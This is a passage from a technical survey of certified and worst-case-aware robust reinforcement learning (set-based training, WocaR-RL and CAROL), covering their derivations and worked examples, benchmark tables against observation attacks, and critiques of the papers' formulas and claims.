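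The coefficients record which neurons depend on the same input. In the two-action network with $s=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the input is $0.5+0.1\beta$. The hidden neurons are $h_1=1+0.2\beta$ and $h_2=0.5-0.1\beta$, so the $\beta$ terms cancel in $Q(A)=h_1+2h_2=2$. At a budget of 0.6, where both neurons are unstable, the zonotope gives a range of 1.83 to 2.2 for $Q(A)$. The exact range is 2 to 2.2, and IBP's is 0 to 4.4.

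At each training step, the algorithm passes the zonotope of observations through the actor to get a zonotope containing every action the attacker could cause. The environment carries out the action at the centre of this zonotope, plus some exploration noise. In the full version of the method, the algorithm then passes the observations and actions through the critic together to get an interval of predicted values.

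The action set contains every action the current network can output under the allowed perturbations. However, the lower end of the value interval is not a lower bound on an attacked agent's return, even with a perfect critic. The critic evaluates each perturbed observation and the resulting action as though the observation were true, whereas a real attack changes the action but not the state.

### Penalising the size of the set

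For a set of critic outputs with centre $c$ and width $w$, and an ordinary TD target $y$, the set-based regression loss is

$$E=\tfrac12(c-y)^2+\frac{\eta_Q}{\epsilon}\ln w.$$

The first term makes the prediction at the centre accurate, and the second makes the set narrower. The logarithm comes from treating the value as uniformly distributed over an interval of width $w$. Its density is then $1/w$, so raising that density means lowering $\ln w$.

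Wendl and colleagues use $\eta_Q=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. If the critic's interval is $[1.3,1.7]$ and the target is 1.9, the accuracy term is 0.08. Halving the interval's width lowers the loss by 0.07, about as much as cutting the error at the centre from 0.4 to 0.15. Each further halving lowers the loss by the same amount, so the width penalty can decrease without limit, and formally a critic that ignores its input has the lowest loss. The penalty's weight, $\eta_Q$, therefore has to stay small. With $\eta_Q=1$, the value function became too flat and training had trouble converging.

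The actor's update is a set-based policy gradient, which has one part for the centre of the action set and one for its generators. The centre follows the critic's slope, as in ordinary DDPG. The generators follow

$$-\frac{\eta_\mu}{\epsilon}\,\nabla_G\left[\omega\sum_j\ln w_j^{\text{action}}+(1-\omega)\ln w^{\text{value}}\right],$$

where $w_j^{\text{action}}$ is the width of the action set in coordinate $j$ and $w^{\text{value}}$ is the width of the critic's interval. Every point in the action set therefore has its own gradient, and the penalty pulls the points towards the centre.

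With $\omega=1$, the penalty applies to any movement of the action, whatever its effect on reward, as in SA-PPO. With $\omega=0$, it applies only to movement that changes the predicted value. The critic needs no sets when $\omega=1$. Wendl and colleagues call this version SA-PC (set-based actor, point-based critic) and the version with sets in both networks SA-SC.

Wendl and colleagues say they aim to maximise the return under the strongest attacker, but neither version computes that return during training. The critic's targets come from single clean next states, and the widths are used only as penalties. Training therefore produces no lower bound on reward, only a network whose output sets are small enough for a separate program to verify afterwards.

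### Verified returns on four control tasks

The verification uses reachability analysis. Starting from the initial state, the CORA toolbox encloses every action that the actor could take under attack, passes states and actions through the equations of motion, and repeats this until the end of the episode. (CAROL carries out a similar calculation during training, with intervals and a learned model.) If the reward at each step is minus a weighted distance from a target state $s^*$, the return cannot fall below

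$$\underline V=-\sum_t\gamma^t\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}_t}w^\top|s-s^*|,$$

where $\mathcal{S}_t$ contains every state the system could have reached by time $t$. Given the correct equations of motion, this is a certified return in the full sense. It covers attacks that plan ahead, because $\mathcal{S}_t$ includes the effects of all earlier perturbations.

Wendl and colleagues then replace the maximum with $w^\top|c_t-s^*|+\tfrac12\mathrm{dia}(w^\top\mathcal{S}_t)$, where $c_t$ is the centre of $\mathcal{S}_t$ and dia is the width. As printed, this formula can give less than the true maximum, and the result is then no longer a lower bound. Suppose $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the line segment from $(1,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$, the target is the origin and both weights are 1. The largest cost is 2, but the formula gives 0 because the two coordinates cancel. Adding the widths of the separate coordinates would avoid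 the problem. The error should be slight in tasks with one position and a velocity weighted at 0.01, but it could matter in tasks with two positions.

The four tasks are small. In the 1D quadrotor task, a drone must reach and hold a given height, and in the 2D version it also moves sideways and tilts. In the third task, the agent balances an inverted pendulum. In the navigation task, a vehicle must drive to a goal without hitting an obstacle. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and Wendl and colleagues trained five agents per method with a budget of 0.1.

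On all four tasks, the verified return of the set-based agents falls more slowly than that of ordinarily trained agents as the test budget grows, and Wendl and colleagues verified the set-based agents for budgets up to nine times as large. SA-PC has the best verified return at large budgets and often the worst at small ones. On the 1D quadrotor, it climbs and descends more slowly, so it reaches the target height later. SA-SC with $\omega=0$ stays close to ordinary DDPG at small budgets, but its verified return falls faster than SA-PC's as the budget grows. With $\omega=0.5$, SA-SC comes close to SA-PC at large budgets.

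Wendl and colleagues also trained agents against three kinds of attack: Naive and Grad, which use the critic to look for a harmful observation, and MAD. On the 1D quadrotor, the Naive and Grad agents did better than ordinary DDPG agents under the attack they had trained on. But none of the three kinds of agent had better verified returns than ordinary agents on any task.

A low verified return can come from a vulnerable agent or from a loose enclosure, so it doesn't show that adversarial training gave no real protection beyond the attacks it used. In an earlier version of the paper, Wendl and colleagues plot the 1D quadrotor's returns under the Naive attack on a scale from $-35$ to $-20$, while the scale for the verified returns goes down to $-150$. The true worst case lies between the attack results and the bounds, and set-based training narrows this gap by making the analysis more precise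 and the agent steadier.

Wendl and colleagues checked whether the comparison favours agents trained on zonotopes, the kind of set that CORA uses, by trying three other verification programs on the navigation task. All four programs verified the set-based agent, but only two verified the ordinary one. CORA took 2 seconds for the set-based agent and 423 seconds for the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach, which does not use zonotopes, took 21 and 130 seconds, so the advantage is not specific to zonotopes.

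On the three tasks that Wendl and colleagues timed, SA-PC took less than twice as long to train as ordinary DDPG, and SA-SC took four to five times as long. Larger networks take longer to train because every unstable neuron adds a generator. On the MuJoCo robot Hopper, SA-PC took nearly eight times as long as ordinary training.

Hopper has no verified return either, because no current toolbox can compute its reachable states. SA-PC's worst returns on Hopper were higher than the other agents' under both random noise and MAD, but these two attacks give only upper bounds on the worst-case return.

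## Learning a worst-case critic: WocaR-RL

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL) uses a worst-case critic, which predicts how much each action will earn if the strongest attacker interferes at every later step. It can therefore penalize an action for what an attacker could do later, unlike the training losses covered so far. Liang and colleagues train the critic on transitions that the agent has already collected, so they don't have to run an attacker in the environment.

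### The worst-case Bellman operator

Take a fixed policy $\pi$ that always picks the same action for a given observation. In a state $s'$, an attacker can bring about exactly the actions in the reachable action set $\mathcal{A}_{adv}(s')$. The worst-case Bellman operator assumes that the attacker picks the most harmful of them:

$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}^\pi Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{adv}(s')}Q(s',a')\right].$$

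This is the operator behind DQN with a minimum over the reachable actions in place of a maximum over all actions.

It is a contraction, which means that it brings any two Q-functions closer together. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $D$, and let $a^*$ be the reachable action in $s'$ with the lowest value under $Q_2$. Then

$$\min_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\le Q_1(s',a^*)\le Q_2(s',a^*)+D=\min_{a'}Q_2(s',a')+D.$$

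The same argument with $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ swapped shows that the two minima differ by at most $D$. The rewards cancel, and averaging over next states cannot increase the largest difference. Multiplying by $\gamma$ then means that the two functions differ by at most $\gamma D$ after one application.

The operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated applications converge to it from any starting point. At $\gamma=0.99$, 69 applications halve the remaining distance. The fixed point is the worst-case action value $\underline{Q}^\pi(s,a)$, because an attacker who can choose a new perturbation in every state can always make the agent take the reachable action with the lowest value. The worst-case value of a state is $\underline{V}^\pi(s)=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{adv}(s)}\underline{Q}^\pi(s,a)$.

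The proof holds only if the policy stays fixed. In the attacked Bellman equation for CAR-DQN, the agent's actions depend on the same Q-function that the update changes, so repeated updates may not converge.

In practice, WocaR-RL uses the superset $\hat{\mathcal{A}}_{adv}$ from output bounds. Let $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ be the operator with this larger set. A minimum over more actions cannot be higher, so $\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q\le\underline{\mathcal{T}}^\pi Q$ for every $Q$. The new operator is also monotone, meaning that lowering $Q$ anywhere never raises $\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q$. Starting from the true worst-case values,

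$$\hat{\mathcal{T}}\underline{Q}^\pi\le\underline{\mathcal{T}}^\pi\underline{Q}^\pi=\underline{Q}^\pi,\qquad \hat{\mathcal{T}}^2\underline{Q}^\pi\le\hat{\mathcal{T}}\underline{Q}^\pi\le\underline{Q}^\pi,$$

and so on. The sequence never rises, and it converges to the fixed point of $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$, because the contraction proof works for any fixed set of actions. That fixed point is therefore a certified lower bound on the worst-case value in every state, not just on a network's output.

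The theorem covers deterministic policies. Liang and colleagues' agents explore during training but not in tests, and the worst-case critic evaluates their test-time behaviour. The operator also works for attackers who alter the agent's actions directly. The set of possible actions is then known, so no network bounds are needed.

### A choice between two routes

Suppose an agent at a fork can take a short route or a long one, and let $\gamma=0.9$. Choosing a route gives no reward, and each route leads to a state where the agent takes one last action. On the short route, the right action earns a reward of 10 and the wrong one $-10$. On the long route, the right action earns 8 and the wrong one 6. An attacker can make the agent take either action in both final states.

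The short route has a natural value of $0.9\times10=9$ and the long route has $0.9\times8=7.2$, so an ordinary agent takes the short one. RADIAL's overlap loss would train the network to keep choosing the short route under attack, because that route has the higher clean value. The worst-case values are $-9$ for the short route and 5.4 for the long one. If the agent ranks the routes by natural value plus $\kappa$ times worst-case value, the short route scores $9-9\kappa$ and the long route scores $7.2+5.4\kappa$, so the agent takes the long route when $\kappa$ exceeds 0.125.

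This ranking depends on the current policy. Training may make the policy robust enough that no perturbation within the budget changes its action in the short route's final state. The reachable set there then contains only the right action, so the worst-case value of the short route rises to 9 and the short route is better at every $\kappa$.

Loose bounds can also change the ranking. Suppose the long route's final state has a third action with reward $-12$. No attacker can make the agent take this action, but the bounds do not rule it out. The lower bound for the long route then falls to $-10.8$, which is valid but far below the true worst-case value of 5.4. The agent now compares $9-9\kappa$ with $7.2-10.8\kappa$, so the short route scores higher at every $\kappa$, and its lead grows with $\kappa$. Valid lower bounds therefore do not guarantee that actions are ranked correctly. If the bounds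 are much looser in some states than in others, the agent may avoid states because their bounds are loose, even when those states are not dangerous.

### Three losses

To learn the worst-case values, WocaR-RL trains the critic $\underline{Q}_\phi$ on a TD error with the new minimum in its target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{est}=\frac1N\sum_{t}\left(\underline{y}_t-\underline{Q}_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right)^2,\qquad \underline{y}_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{a\in\hat{\mathcal{A}}_{adv}(s_{t+1})}\underline{Q}_\phi(s_{t+1},a).$$

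The current policy affects this target only through the set of reachable actions. The algorithm can recompute that set for the new policy, so it can reuse transitions that earlier versions of the agent collected. By contrast, training a learned attacker like the one in ATLA requires new episodes with the current agent.

The policy then has to favour actions with high worst-case values. In its general form, the loss for this is

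$$\mathcal{L}_{wst}=-\frac1N\sum_t\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s_t)\,\underline{Q}_\phi(s_t,a).$$

The loss at the fork is 1.8 when the agent picks each route with probability 0.5. It falls to $-3.96$ when the agent takes the long route with probability 0.9.

The remaining loss is SA-PPO's penalty on changes of action, with a weight for how much the choice of action matters in each state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg}=\frac1N\sum_t w(s_t)\max_{\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s_t)}\mathrm{Dist}\big(\pi_\theta(s_t),\pi_\theta(\tilde s)\big),\qquad w(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

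Here Dist is a distance between action distributions, such as the KL divergence. In the example, the weight is 20 in the short route's final state and 2 in the long route's, so the penalty is ten times as strong where a mistake lowers the return by ten times as much. The penalty also makes the network steadier, which shrinks the reachable set and raises the critic's worst-case value towards the natural one.

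The agent minimises $\mathcal{L}_{RL}+\kappa_{wst}\mathcal{L}_{wst}+\kappa_{reg}\mathcal{L}_{reg}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the loss of the underlying algorithm. The critic trains separately on $\mathcal{L}_{est}$.

### WocaR-PPO

Each round of training with PPO follows these steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes. The algorithm computes the advantages $A_t$ and updates the ordinary critic $V$, as in plain PPO.
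2. For every next state in the batch, IBP bounds the policy's mean action, which gives a box of possibly reachable actions.
3. Gradient descent runs for 50 steps inside the box to find the action with the lowest output from the worst-case critic.
4. That output goes into the target $\underline{y}_t$, and the worst-case critic takes a training step.
5. The algorithm computes the weight of each state and uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a gradient search with added noise, to find the perturbation that shifts the policy most.
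6. The policy takes a PPO step on a modified advantage, together with the weighted penalty.

The modified advantage is $B_t=A_t+\kappa_{wst}\,\underline{Q}_\phi(s_t,a_t)$, and the PPO part of the objective becomes

$$\min\left(\rho_tB_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\eta,1+\eta)B_t\right).$$

The pseudocode minimises this expression, presumably because a minus sign is missing. If the agent takes each route half the time, the natural value of the fork is 8.1, and the advantages are $+0.9$ for the short route and $-0.9$ for the long one. At $\kappa_{wst}=0.8$, the final setting for three of the four robots, the modified advantages are $-6.3$ and $+3.42$, so training moves the agent to the long route. At $\kappa_{wst}=0.125$, both are $-0.225$, so training favours neither route on average.

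An advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, but the added term is a value with no average subtracted. If every action in a state has a very negative worst-case value, $B_t$ is negative for all of them, and each update lowers the probability of the action the agent took. These effects cancel on average in an unclipped update, because the probabilities must sum to 1, but they make the updates noisier.

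PPO has no network for $Q^\pi$, so WocaR-PPO replaces the weight $w(s)$ with $V(s)-\min_a\underline{Q}_\phi(s,a)$. In the two final states, the weights are still 20 and 2. At the fork, the weight is 18 for an agent that takes the short route, compared with 1.8 under the original definition. The PPO version therefore also puts a high weight on states where a bad action leads to danger later.

Liang and colleagues apply the same changes to A2C, a variant of A3C, and call the result WocaR-A2C. Its pseudocode adds $\kappa_{wst}\,\underline{Q}_\phi(s_t,a_t)$ to the policy loss as a separate term. That term doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so its gradient with respect to them would be zero. The intended loss presumably multiplies the worst-case value by the log-probability of the action, as A2C does with the advantage.

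### WocaR-DQN

A DQN agent has no separate policy network, so WocaR-DQN uses three Q-networks. An ordinary network $Q_v$ learns natural values with the usual target, a robust network $Q_r$ selects the actions, and a worst-case critic evaluates $Q_r$'s policy.

For each batch of stored transitions, the algorithm first updates $Q_v$. It then runs IBP on $Q_r$ in the next states, keeps the actions that the bounds cannot rule out, and uses the lowest critic output among them in the critic's target. (The pseudocode keeps an action only if its upper bound strictly exceeds every lower bound, including its own. At a budget of zero no action passes this test, so an implementation needs "at least" there.) Finally it updates $Q_r$ with SA-DQN's penalty, weighted by the normalised range of $Q_v$ in that state, and with the target

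$$y^r=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\left[\kappa\,Q_{v}(s',a')+(1-\kappa)\,\underline{Q}_\phi(s',a')\right],$$

where $Q_v$ is the target copy of the ordinary network.

This formula does not fit the schedule for $\kappa$. Liang and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as the weight on the worst case and keep it at zero for the first 2 million steps before raising it to 0.5. But in the formula, $\kappa=0$ puts all the weight on the worst-case critic, so training would start fully pessimistic and become less so. The two weights are most likely swapped, though their earlier workshop version has the same formula.

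Both readings give equal weights at the end of training, and the difference is also small while the perturbation budget is close to zero, because the worst-case critic then evaluates the agent's own policy. Between these two stages, the readings differ considerably. Liang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone who reimplements WocaR-DQN can check there which way the weight works.

The target has another gap, which exchanging the weights does not fix. A worst-case action value assumes that its input action is executed and counts attacks only from the next state onward. In the short route's final state, both $Q_v$ and $\underline{Q}_\phi$ therefore give 10 for the right action, and the maximum selects it. Whatever the weights, the target at the fork is $0.9\times10=9$ for the short route and 7.2 for the long route, so WocaR-DQN as printed would take the short route.

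The target does account for attacks that come one step later. If a corridor with a single possible action led from the fork to each final state, the natural and worst-case values would be 9 and $-9$ in the short route's corridor and 7.2 and 5.4 in the long route's. The agent would switch to the long route once the worst-case critic had more than a ninth of the weight. In an Atari game one step lasts a fraction of a second, so the gap probably matters little there, but it could matter in tasks with few decisions, each with large consequences. WocaR-PPO doesn't have this gap, because it uses the worst-case value of the action taken in the current state.

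### From the theorem to a trained critic

Liang and colleagues say WocaR-RL directly estimates and improves a lower bound on the agent's reward. The theorem supports this claim if one applies $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ exactly, in every state and for every action, until the values converge. The algorithm instead fits a network to sampled transitions while the policy keeps changing.

If each fitted update differs from the exact update by at most $\delta$ in every state, the contraction property limits the final error to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Subtracting that amount from the critic's output would restore a true lower bound. But $\delta$ is unknown, since it is the largest error over all states, including those the agent has never visited.

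Gradient descent may stop at an action that is not the worst one in the box, which makes the target too high. A superset that is too large makes the target too low. Noise in the critic also lowers the target, because the minimum tends to pick an action whose value the network underestimates. If two actions are both worth 5 and the network's estimate for each is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability, the expected minimum is 4.5.

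The paper is also inconsistent about how it computes the bounds. The pseudocode for WocaR-PPO uses IBP to bound the policy network and a gradient search for the penalty, but the appendix on experiments lists PGD for the bounds and convex relaxation for the penalty. PGD finds only some of the actions an attacker can cause, so a box built from its results could be too small, in which case even an exact fixed point would not be a lower bound. The appendix may have the two methods swapped, since switching them would match the pseudocode.

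Liang and colleagues tested agents every 20 iterations on Walker2d and Ant, and found that the critic's values followed the trend of the rewards under attack. This supports using the critic as a training signal, but it cannot show that the values are below the true worst case, because the values and rewards are on different scales.

### Simulated robots under learned attackers

Liang and colleagues tested their agents against two kinds of learned attacker, PA-AD and SA-RL. SA-RL learns the perturbation directly. For each kind, they trained 100 attackers and reported the agent's lowest reward against any of them, so this is a much harder test than MAD or PGD. The table gives means and standard deviations over 50 episodes.

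| Robot (budget) | Agent | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | PPO | 7,117 ± 98 | −660 ± 218 | −356 ± 407 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,632 ± 20 | 3,028 ± 23 | 2,512 ± 16 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 6,157 ± 852 | 5,058 ± 418 | 2,576 ± 548 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 6,289 ± 342 | 4,872 ± 379 | 3,840 ± 273 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 ± 14 | 3,253 ± 131 | 2,674 ± 168 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 6,032 ± 68 | 5,365 ± 54 | 4,269 ± 172 |
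| Hopper (0.075) | PPO | 3,167 ± 542 | 636 ± 9 | 160 ± 136 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,705 ± 2 | 1,076 ± 791 | 856 ± 21 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 3,291 ± 600 | 1,772 ± 802 | 1,232 ± 350 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 ± 237 | 1,529 ± 284 | 2,521 ± 325 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 ± 44 | 1,722 ± 186 | 1,439 ± 204 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 3,616 ± 99 | 2,390 ± 145 | 2,579 ± 229 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | PPO | 4,472 ± 635 | 1,086 ± 516 | 804 ± 130 |
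| | SA-PPO | 4,487 ± 61 | 2,908 ± 336 | 1,042 ± 353 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 3,842 ± 475 | 3,663 ± 707 | 1,224 ± 770 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,178 ± 529 | 3,450 ± 178 | 2,248 ± 131 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,251 ± 12 | 3,320 ± 245 | 1,395 ± 194 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 4,156 ± 495 | 3,770 ± 196 | 2,722 ± 173 |
| Ant (0.15) | PPO | 5,687 ± 758 | −872 ± 436 | −2,580 ± 872 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 ± 384 | 2,511 ± 1,117 | −1,296 ± 923 |
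| | ATLA-PPO | 5,359 ± 153 | 3,765 ± 101 | 220 ± 338 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 ± 106 | 3,694 ± 188 | 2,986 ± 364 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,076 ± 254 | 3,188 ± 115 | 1,544 ± 194 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 5,596 ± 225 | 3,822 ± 185 | 3,164 ± 163 |

WocaR-PPO has the highest mean under both attacks on all four robots. On Walker2d under PA-AD, it scores 2,722, compared with 2,248 for PA-ATLA-PPO and 1,395 for RADIAL-PPO, and both gaps are well outside the spread between episodes. On Hopper under PA-AD, it leads PA-ATLA-PPO by only 58 points, about as much as chance variation over 50 episodes could produce. But PA-ATLA-PPO was trained against PA-AD. Under SA-RL, its Hopper score drops to 1,529, while WocaR-PPO scores 2,390. This fits Liang and colleagues' argument that an agent trained against one attacker may overfit to it.

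RADIAL-PPO does worse in these results than in its own paper's tests. On Walker2d, its return is 4,494 under MAD and 1,395 under PA-AD. It still has the best natural return there, about 1,100 points above WocaR-PPO's, so WocaR-PPO gives up some natural return for its added robustness.

As in RADIAL's own tests, the spreads don't include the variation between training runs. Liang and colleagues chose the agents they report from a set of 30, taking ones with "medium performance", but they don't say which score they ranked by. RADIAL-PPO's natural returns match those published by Oikarinen and colleagues almost exactly, which suggests that Liang and colleagues tested the released RADIAL-PPO agents rather than a typical run of their own.

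An independent comparison by Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, gave mixed results. They trained the same kinds of PPO agent and tested the median training run of each against eight attacks, including four learned ones, at the same budgets. The table gives the lowest average return that any attack produced.

| Robot | PPO with SA-PPO's penalty | ATLA-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
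|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,839 ± 1,492 | 3,504 ± 720 | 3,235 ± 1,058 | 1,566 ± 1,081 |
| Hopper | 1,528 ± 353 | 1,806 ± 665 | 1,020 ± 134 | 1,575 ± 410 |
| Walker2d | 281 ± 898 | 2,359 ± 1,721 | 1,625 ± 1,791 | 3,791 ± 1,045 |
| Ant | 3,196 ± 83 | 2,408 ± 98 | 2,700 ± 133 | −637 ± 195 |

WocaR-PPO is clearly the best of the four on Walker2d, where it does better than in the original paper. It is the worst on HalfCheetah and Ant, and on Ant it loses reward under a PA-AD attacker while the other three keep at least 2,400. WocaR-PPO had less training than the others on HalfCheetah, which may explain part of that result, but on Ant it had as many steps as PPO with SA-PPO's penalty.

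Nakanishi and colleagues also tried combining the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous control that learns from stored experience, and report that the combination did not perform consistently across the four robots. This is disappointing because the critic's main advantage is supposed to be that it can learn from old data. Together with the Ant result, it suggests that WocaR-RL is sensitive to its settings and that the ranking in the original table is not settled.

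### Atari games

On Atari, Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-DQN with SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. The scores under PA-AD at a budget of 3/255 are as follows.

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.0 ± 2.2 | 18.7 ± 2.6 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 19.7 ± 2.4 |
| Freeway | 4.7 ± 2.9 | 9.5 ± 3.8 | 10.8 ± 3.6 | 12.3 ± 3.2 |
| BankHeist | 102 ± 92 | 489 ± 106 | 508 ± 85 | 754 ± 102 |
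| RoadRunner | 203 ± 65 | 5,516 ± 4,684 | 1,290 ± 4,015 | 8,239 ± 2,766 |

The clearest gain is in BankHeist. In Freeway and Pong, the lead over the next-best agent is smaller than the spread between episodes. The paper reports a 539% improvement over RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner, but that percentage is large mainly because RADIAL-DQN's score is so small. RADIAL-DQN's standard deviation is three times its mean, which suggests that it scored close to nothing in most episodes and very well in a few. SA-DQN's range overlaps with WocaR-DQN's, and WocaR-DQN loses more than 80% of its natural score of 44,156.

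At 1/255, the three robust agents' scores are much closer together. In RoadRunner, they score between 36,310 and 38,954 under PA-AD, with spreads of thousands of points. WocaR-DQN's lead is larger in Freeway, where it scores 24.9 and SA-DQN scores 20.1.

These agents are also difficult to reproduce. Liang and colleagues report a score of 38,720 for WocaR-DQN in RoadRunner under PGD at 3/255, while the reimplementation by Li and colleagues scored 19,386. Either the details of the algorithm matter greatly or results vary widely between training runs.

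ATLA and PA-ATLA have no DQN versions, so the Atari comparison with learned-attacker training uses WocaR-A2C. In BankHeist, under PA-AD at 3/255, WocaR-A2C scores 879 ± 128, compared with 757 ± 132 for PA-ATLA-A2C, 644 ± 153 for SA-A2C and 314 ± 116 for ordinary A2C. The three robust agents have natural scores between 1,029 and 1,089, somewhat below ordinary A2C's 1,228.

### Which parts of the method matter

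Liang and colleagues removed parts of WocaR-PPO one at a time. Removing the state weights reduces robustness, most of all under the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks. Adding the weights to SA-PPO also improves it, so they are useful even without a worst-case critic.

Removing the whole penalty $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ also lowers the scores under attack. On Hopper, the agent still does better than the ATLA agents, even though they are trained with a similar penalty. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from optimising the worst-case value.

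They also trained agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with 40 values of $\kappa_{wst}$ between 0 and 1. Higher values raised the reward under attack and lowered the natural return, as in the two-route example, where the safer choice has a natural value 1.8 points lower.

None of these ablations changes the bounds. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tighter relaxation might improve the results, but they don't test one, nor do they compare the certified superset with a set of actions found by a simple search. It is therefore unclear how much of WocaR-RL's robustness comes from the certified bounds and how much comes from planning for later attacks in general.

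Nakanishi and colleagues' method gives some indirect evidence, because it learns a worst-case critic for SAC without certified bounds. Its VALT-EPS version computes the target as if the attacker sometimes shows the most harmful observation a gradient search can find, and otherwise a random one within the budget. The minimum is over observations instead of actions, so the method also suits stochastic policies. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the idealised operator is a contraction, but the search can miss the worst observation, which makes the estimated values too high.

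On HalfCheetah, the lowest average return of VALT-EPS under any attack is 4,647, compared with 3,504 for the best PPO agent. On Ant it is only 1,487, less than half the return of PPO with SA-PPO's penalty. Some of the robustness comes from using SAC, since an ordinary SAC agent still gets a return of 2,979 under attack on Hopper. But the HalfCheetah result shows that an agent can learn to plan for later attacks without certified bounds in its training.

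## Bounding the return of a whole episode with a learned model: CAROL

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL (certifiably robust reinforcement learning). The method aims for a proven lower bound on the return under attack, whereas a worst-case critic gives only a prediction. CAROL learns a model of the environment, runs the policy in that model on whole ranges of states at once, and adds up the lowest rewards those ranges allow. If the model were exact, the total would be a certified lower bound on the return.

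### Running a policy on sets of states

The calculation uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that covers every possible run of a program at once. It replaces each variable with a set that is easy to store, such as an interval, and each operation $f$ with a version $f^\#$ that works on sets and satisfies

$$\{f(s):\ s\in S\}\subseteq f^\#(S)\qquad\text{for every set }S.$$

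The result includes every value that $f$ can produce, and may include some that it can't. IBP is abstract interpretation of a single neural network, and CAROL applies abstract interpretation to the whole loop of attacker, policy and environment.

Let the box $S_t$ contain every state that the agent could be in at time $t$. One step of the loop then works as follows:

1. Widening $S_t$ by $\epsilon$ in every coordinate gives a box with every observation the attacker could supply.
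2. Passing that box through the policy network gives a box of actions $A_t$.
3. Passing $S_t$ and $A_t$ through the learned model gives a box of next states and an interval of rewards. CAROL widens both by a margin $\varepsilon_E$ for the model's errors.
4. The reward interval goes into a running total.

The third step uses the original $S_t$ rather than the widened box because the attack does not change the true state. After $T$ steps, the lower end of the total is the worst-case reward for that starting state. The sequence of boxes is the certificate, since anyone with the policy and the model can repeat the calculation.

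Random noise needs separate treatment, because a set that contained every value of a Gaussian would be unbounded. CAROL draws the noise in advance, finds the worst case for that draw, and averages the results over $N$ draws and starting states. This requires noise that does not depend on the state. The average is conservative, because the worst case for a known draw allows for attackers who, unlike real ones, can foresee the noise.

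### A two-step example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a state that is a single number. The next state is $s'=s+a$ plus noise with mean zero, the reward is $s+a$, and the policy plays the number it observes. The agent starts at 1, and the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5. Leaving out the noise, which averages to zero, the two steps look like this:

| | No attack | Intervals |
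|---|---|---|
| First observation and action | 1 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| First reward and next state | 2 | [1.5, 2.5] |
| Second observation and action | 2 | [1, 3] |
| Second reward | 4 | [2.5, 5.5] |
| Total reward | 6 | [4, 8] |

The certified lower bound of 4 is exact, because an attacker who lowers both observations by 0.5 makes the agent play 0.5 and then 1, for rewards of 1.5 and 2.5. The other attacks that Yang and colleagues try reduce the return less. For example, shifting the observations by $-0.2$ and $-0.3$ leaves a total of 5.1.

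### Training on the gap

CAROL builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which trains the policy mostly on data simulated by a learned model. The algorithm alternates between fitting the model to real transitions, generating new data with the current policy, and updating the policy. For each policy update, it picks a stored state and runs two rollouts in the model from there. An ordinary rollout gives the nominal reward $R^o$, and a rollout on boxes gives the worst-case reward $R_{\min}$. Training then solves

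$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}+\lambda\left(R^o-R_{\min}-\Delta\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}$ is MBPO's ordinary loss and $\Delta$ is the largest drop in reward that the user will accept. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes the place of RADIAL's fixed weight on the adversarial loss. It rises while the gap $R^o-R_{\min}$ exceeds $\Delta$ and falls, at most to zero, once the gap is smaller. In the example the gap is 2, so with $\Delta=1.5$ the pressure on the policy would keep growing until the gap had shrunk by a quarter.

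A policy can shrink the gap by depending less on what it observes. In the example, an agent that plays $4/3$ at both steps regardless of its observations also earns 6, and no attack can change that. In most tasks, though, an agent that ignored its observations would earn less, because it needs them to act well.

Limiting the gap is different from maximising the worst case. Suppose one policy earns 10 normally and at least 7 under attack, while another earns 8 normally and at least 6.5 under attack. With $\Delta=2$, CAROL has to reject the first policy, although its normal return and its guaranteed return under attack are both higher. If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ grows without bound.

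In the later published version, Yang and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the limit, the solution of this min-max problem also meets it, and no policy that meets the limit has a lower ordinary loss. The proof concerns the exact solution, which gradient descent on neural networks may not find.

Yang and colleagues trained CAROL with rollouts of a single step in all their experiments, so $R_{\min}$ was a lower bound on only the next reward, not on the return of a whole episode. For a walking robot, whose reward depends largely on its forward speed, the penalty accounts for an immediate loss of speed but not for a stumble that leads to a fall ten steps later.

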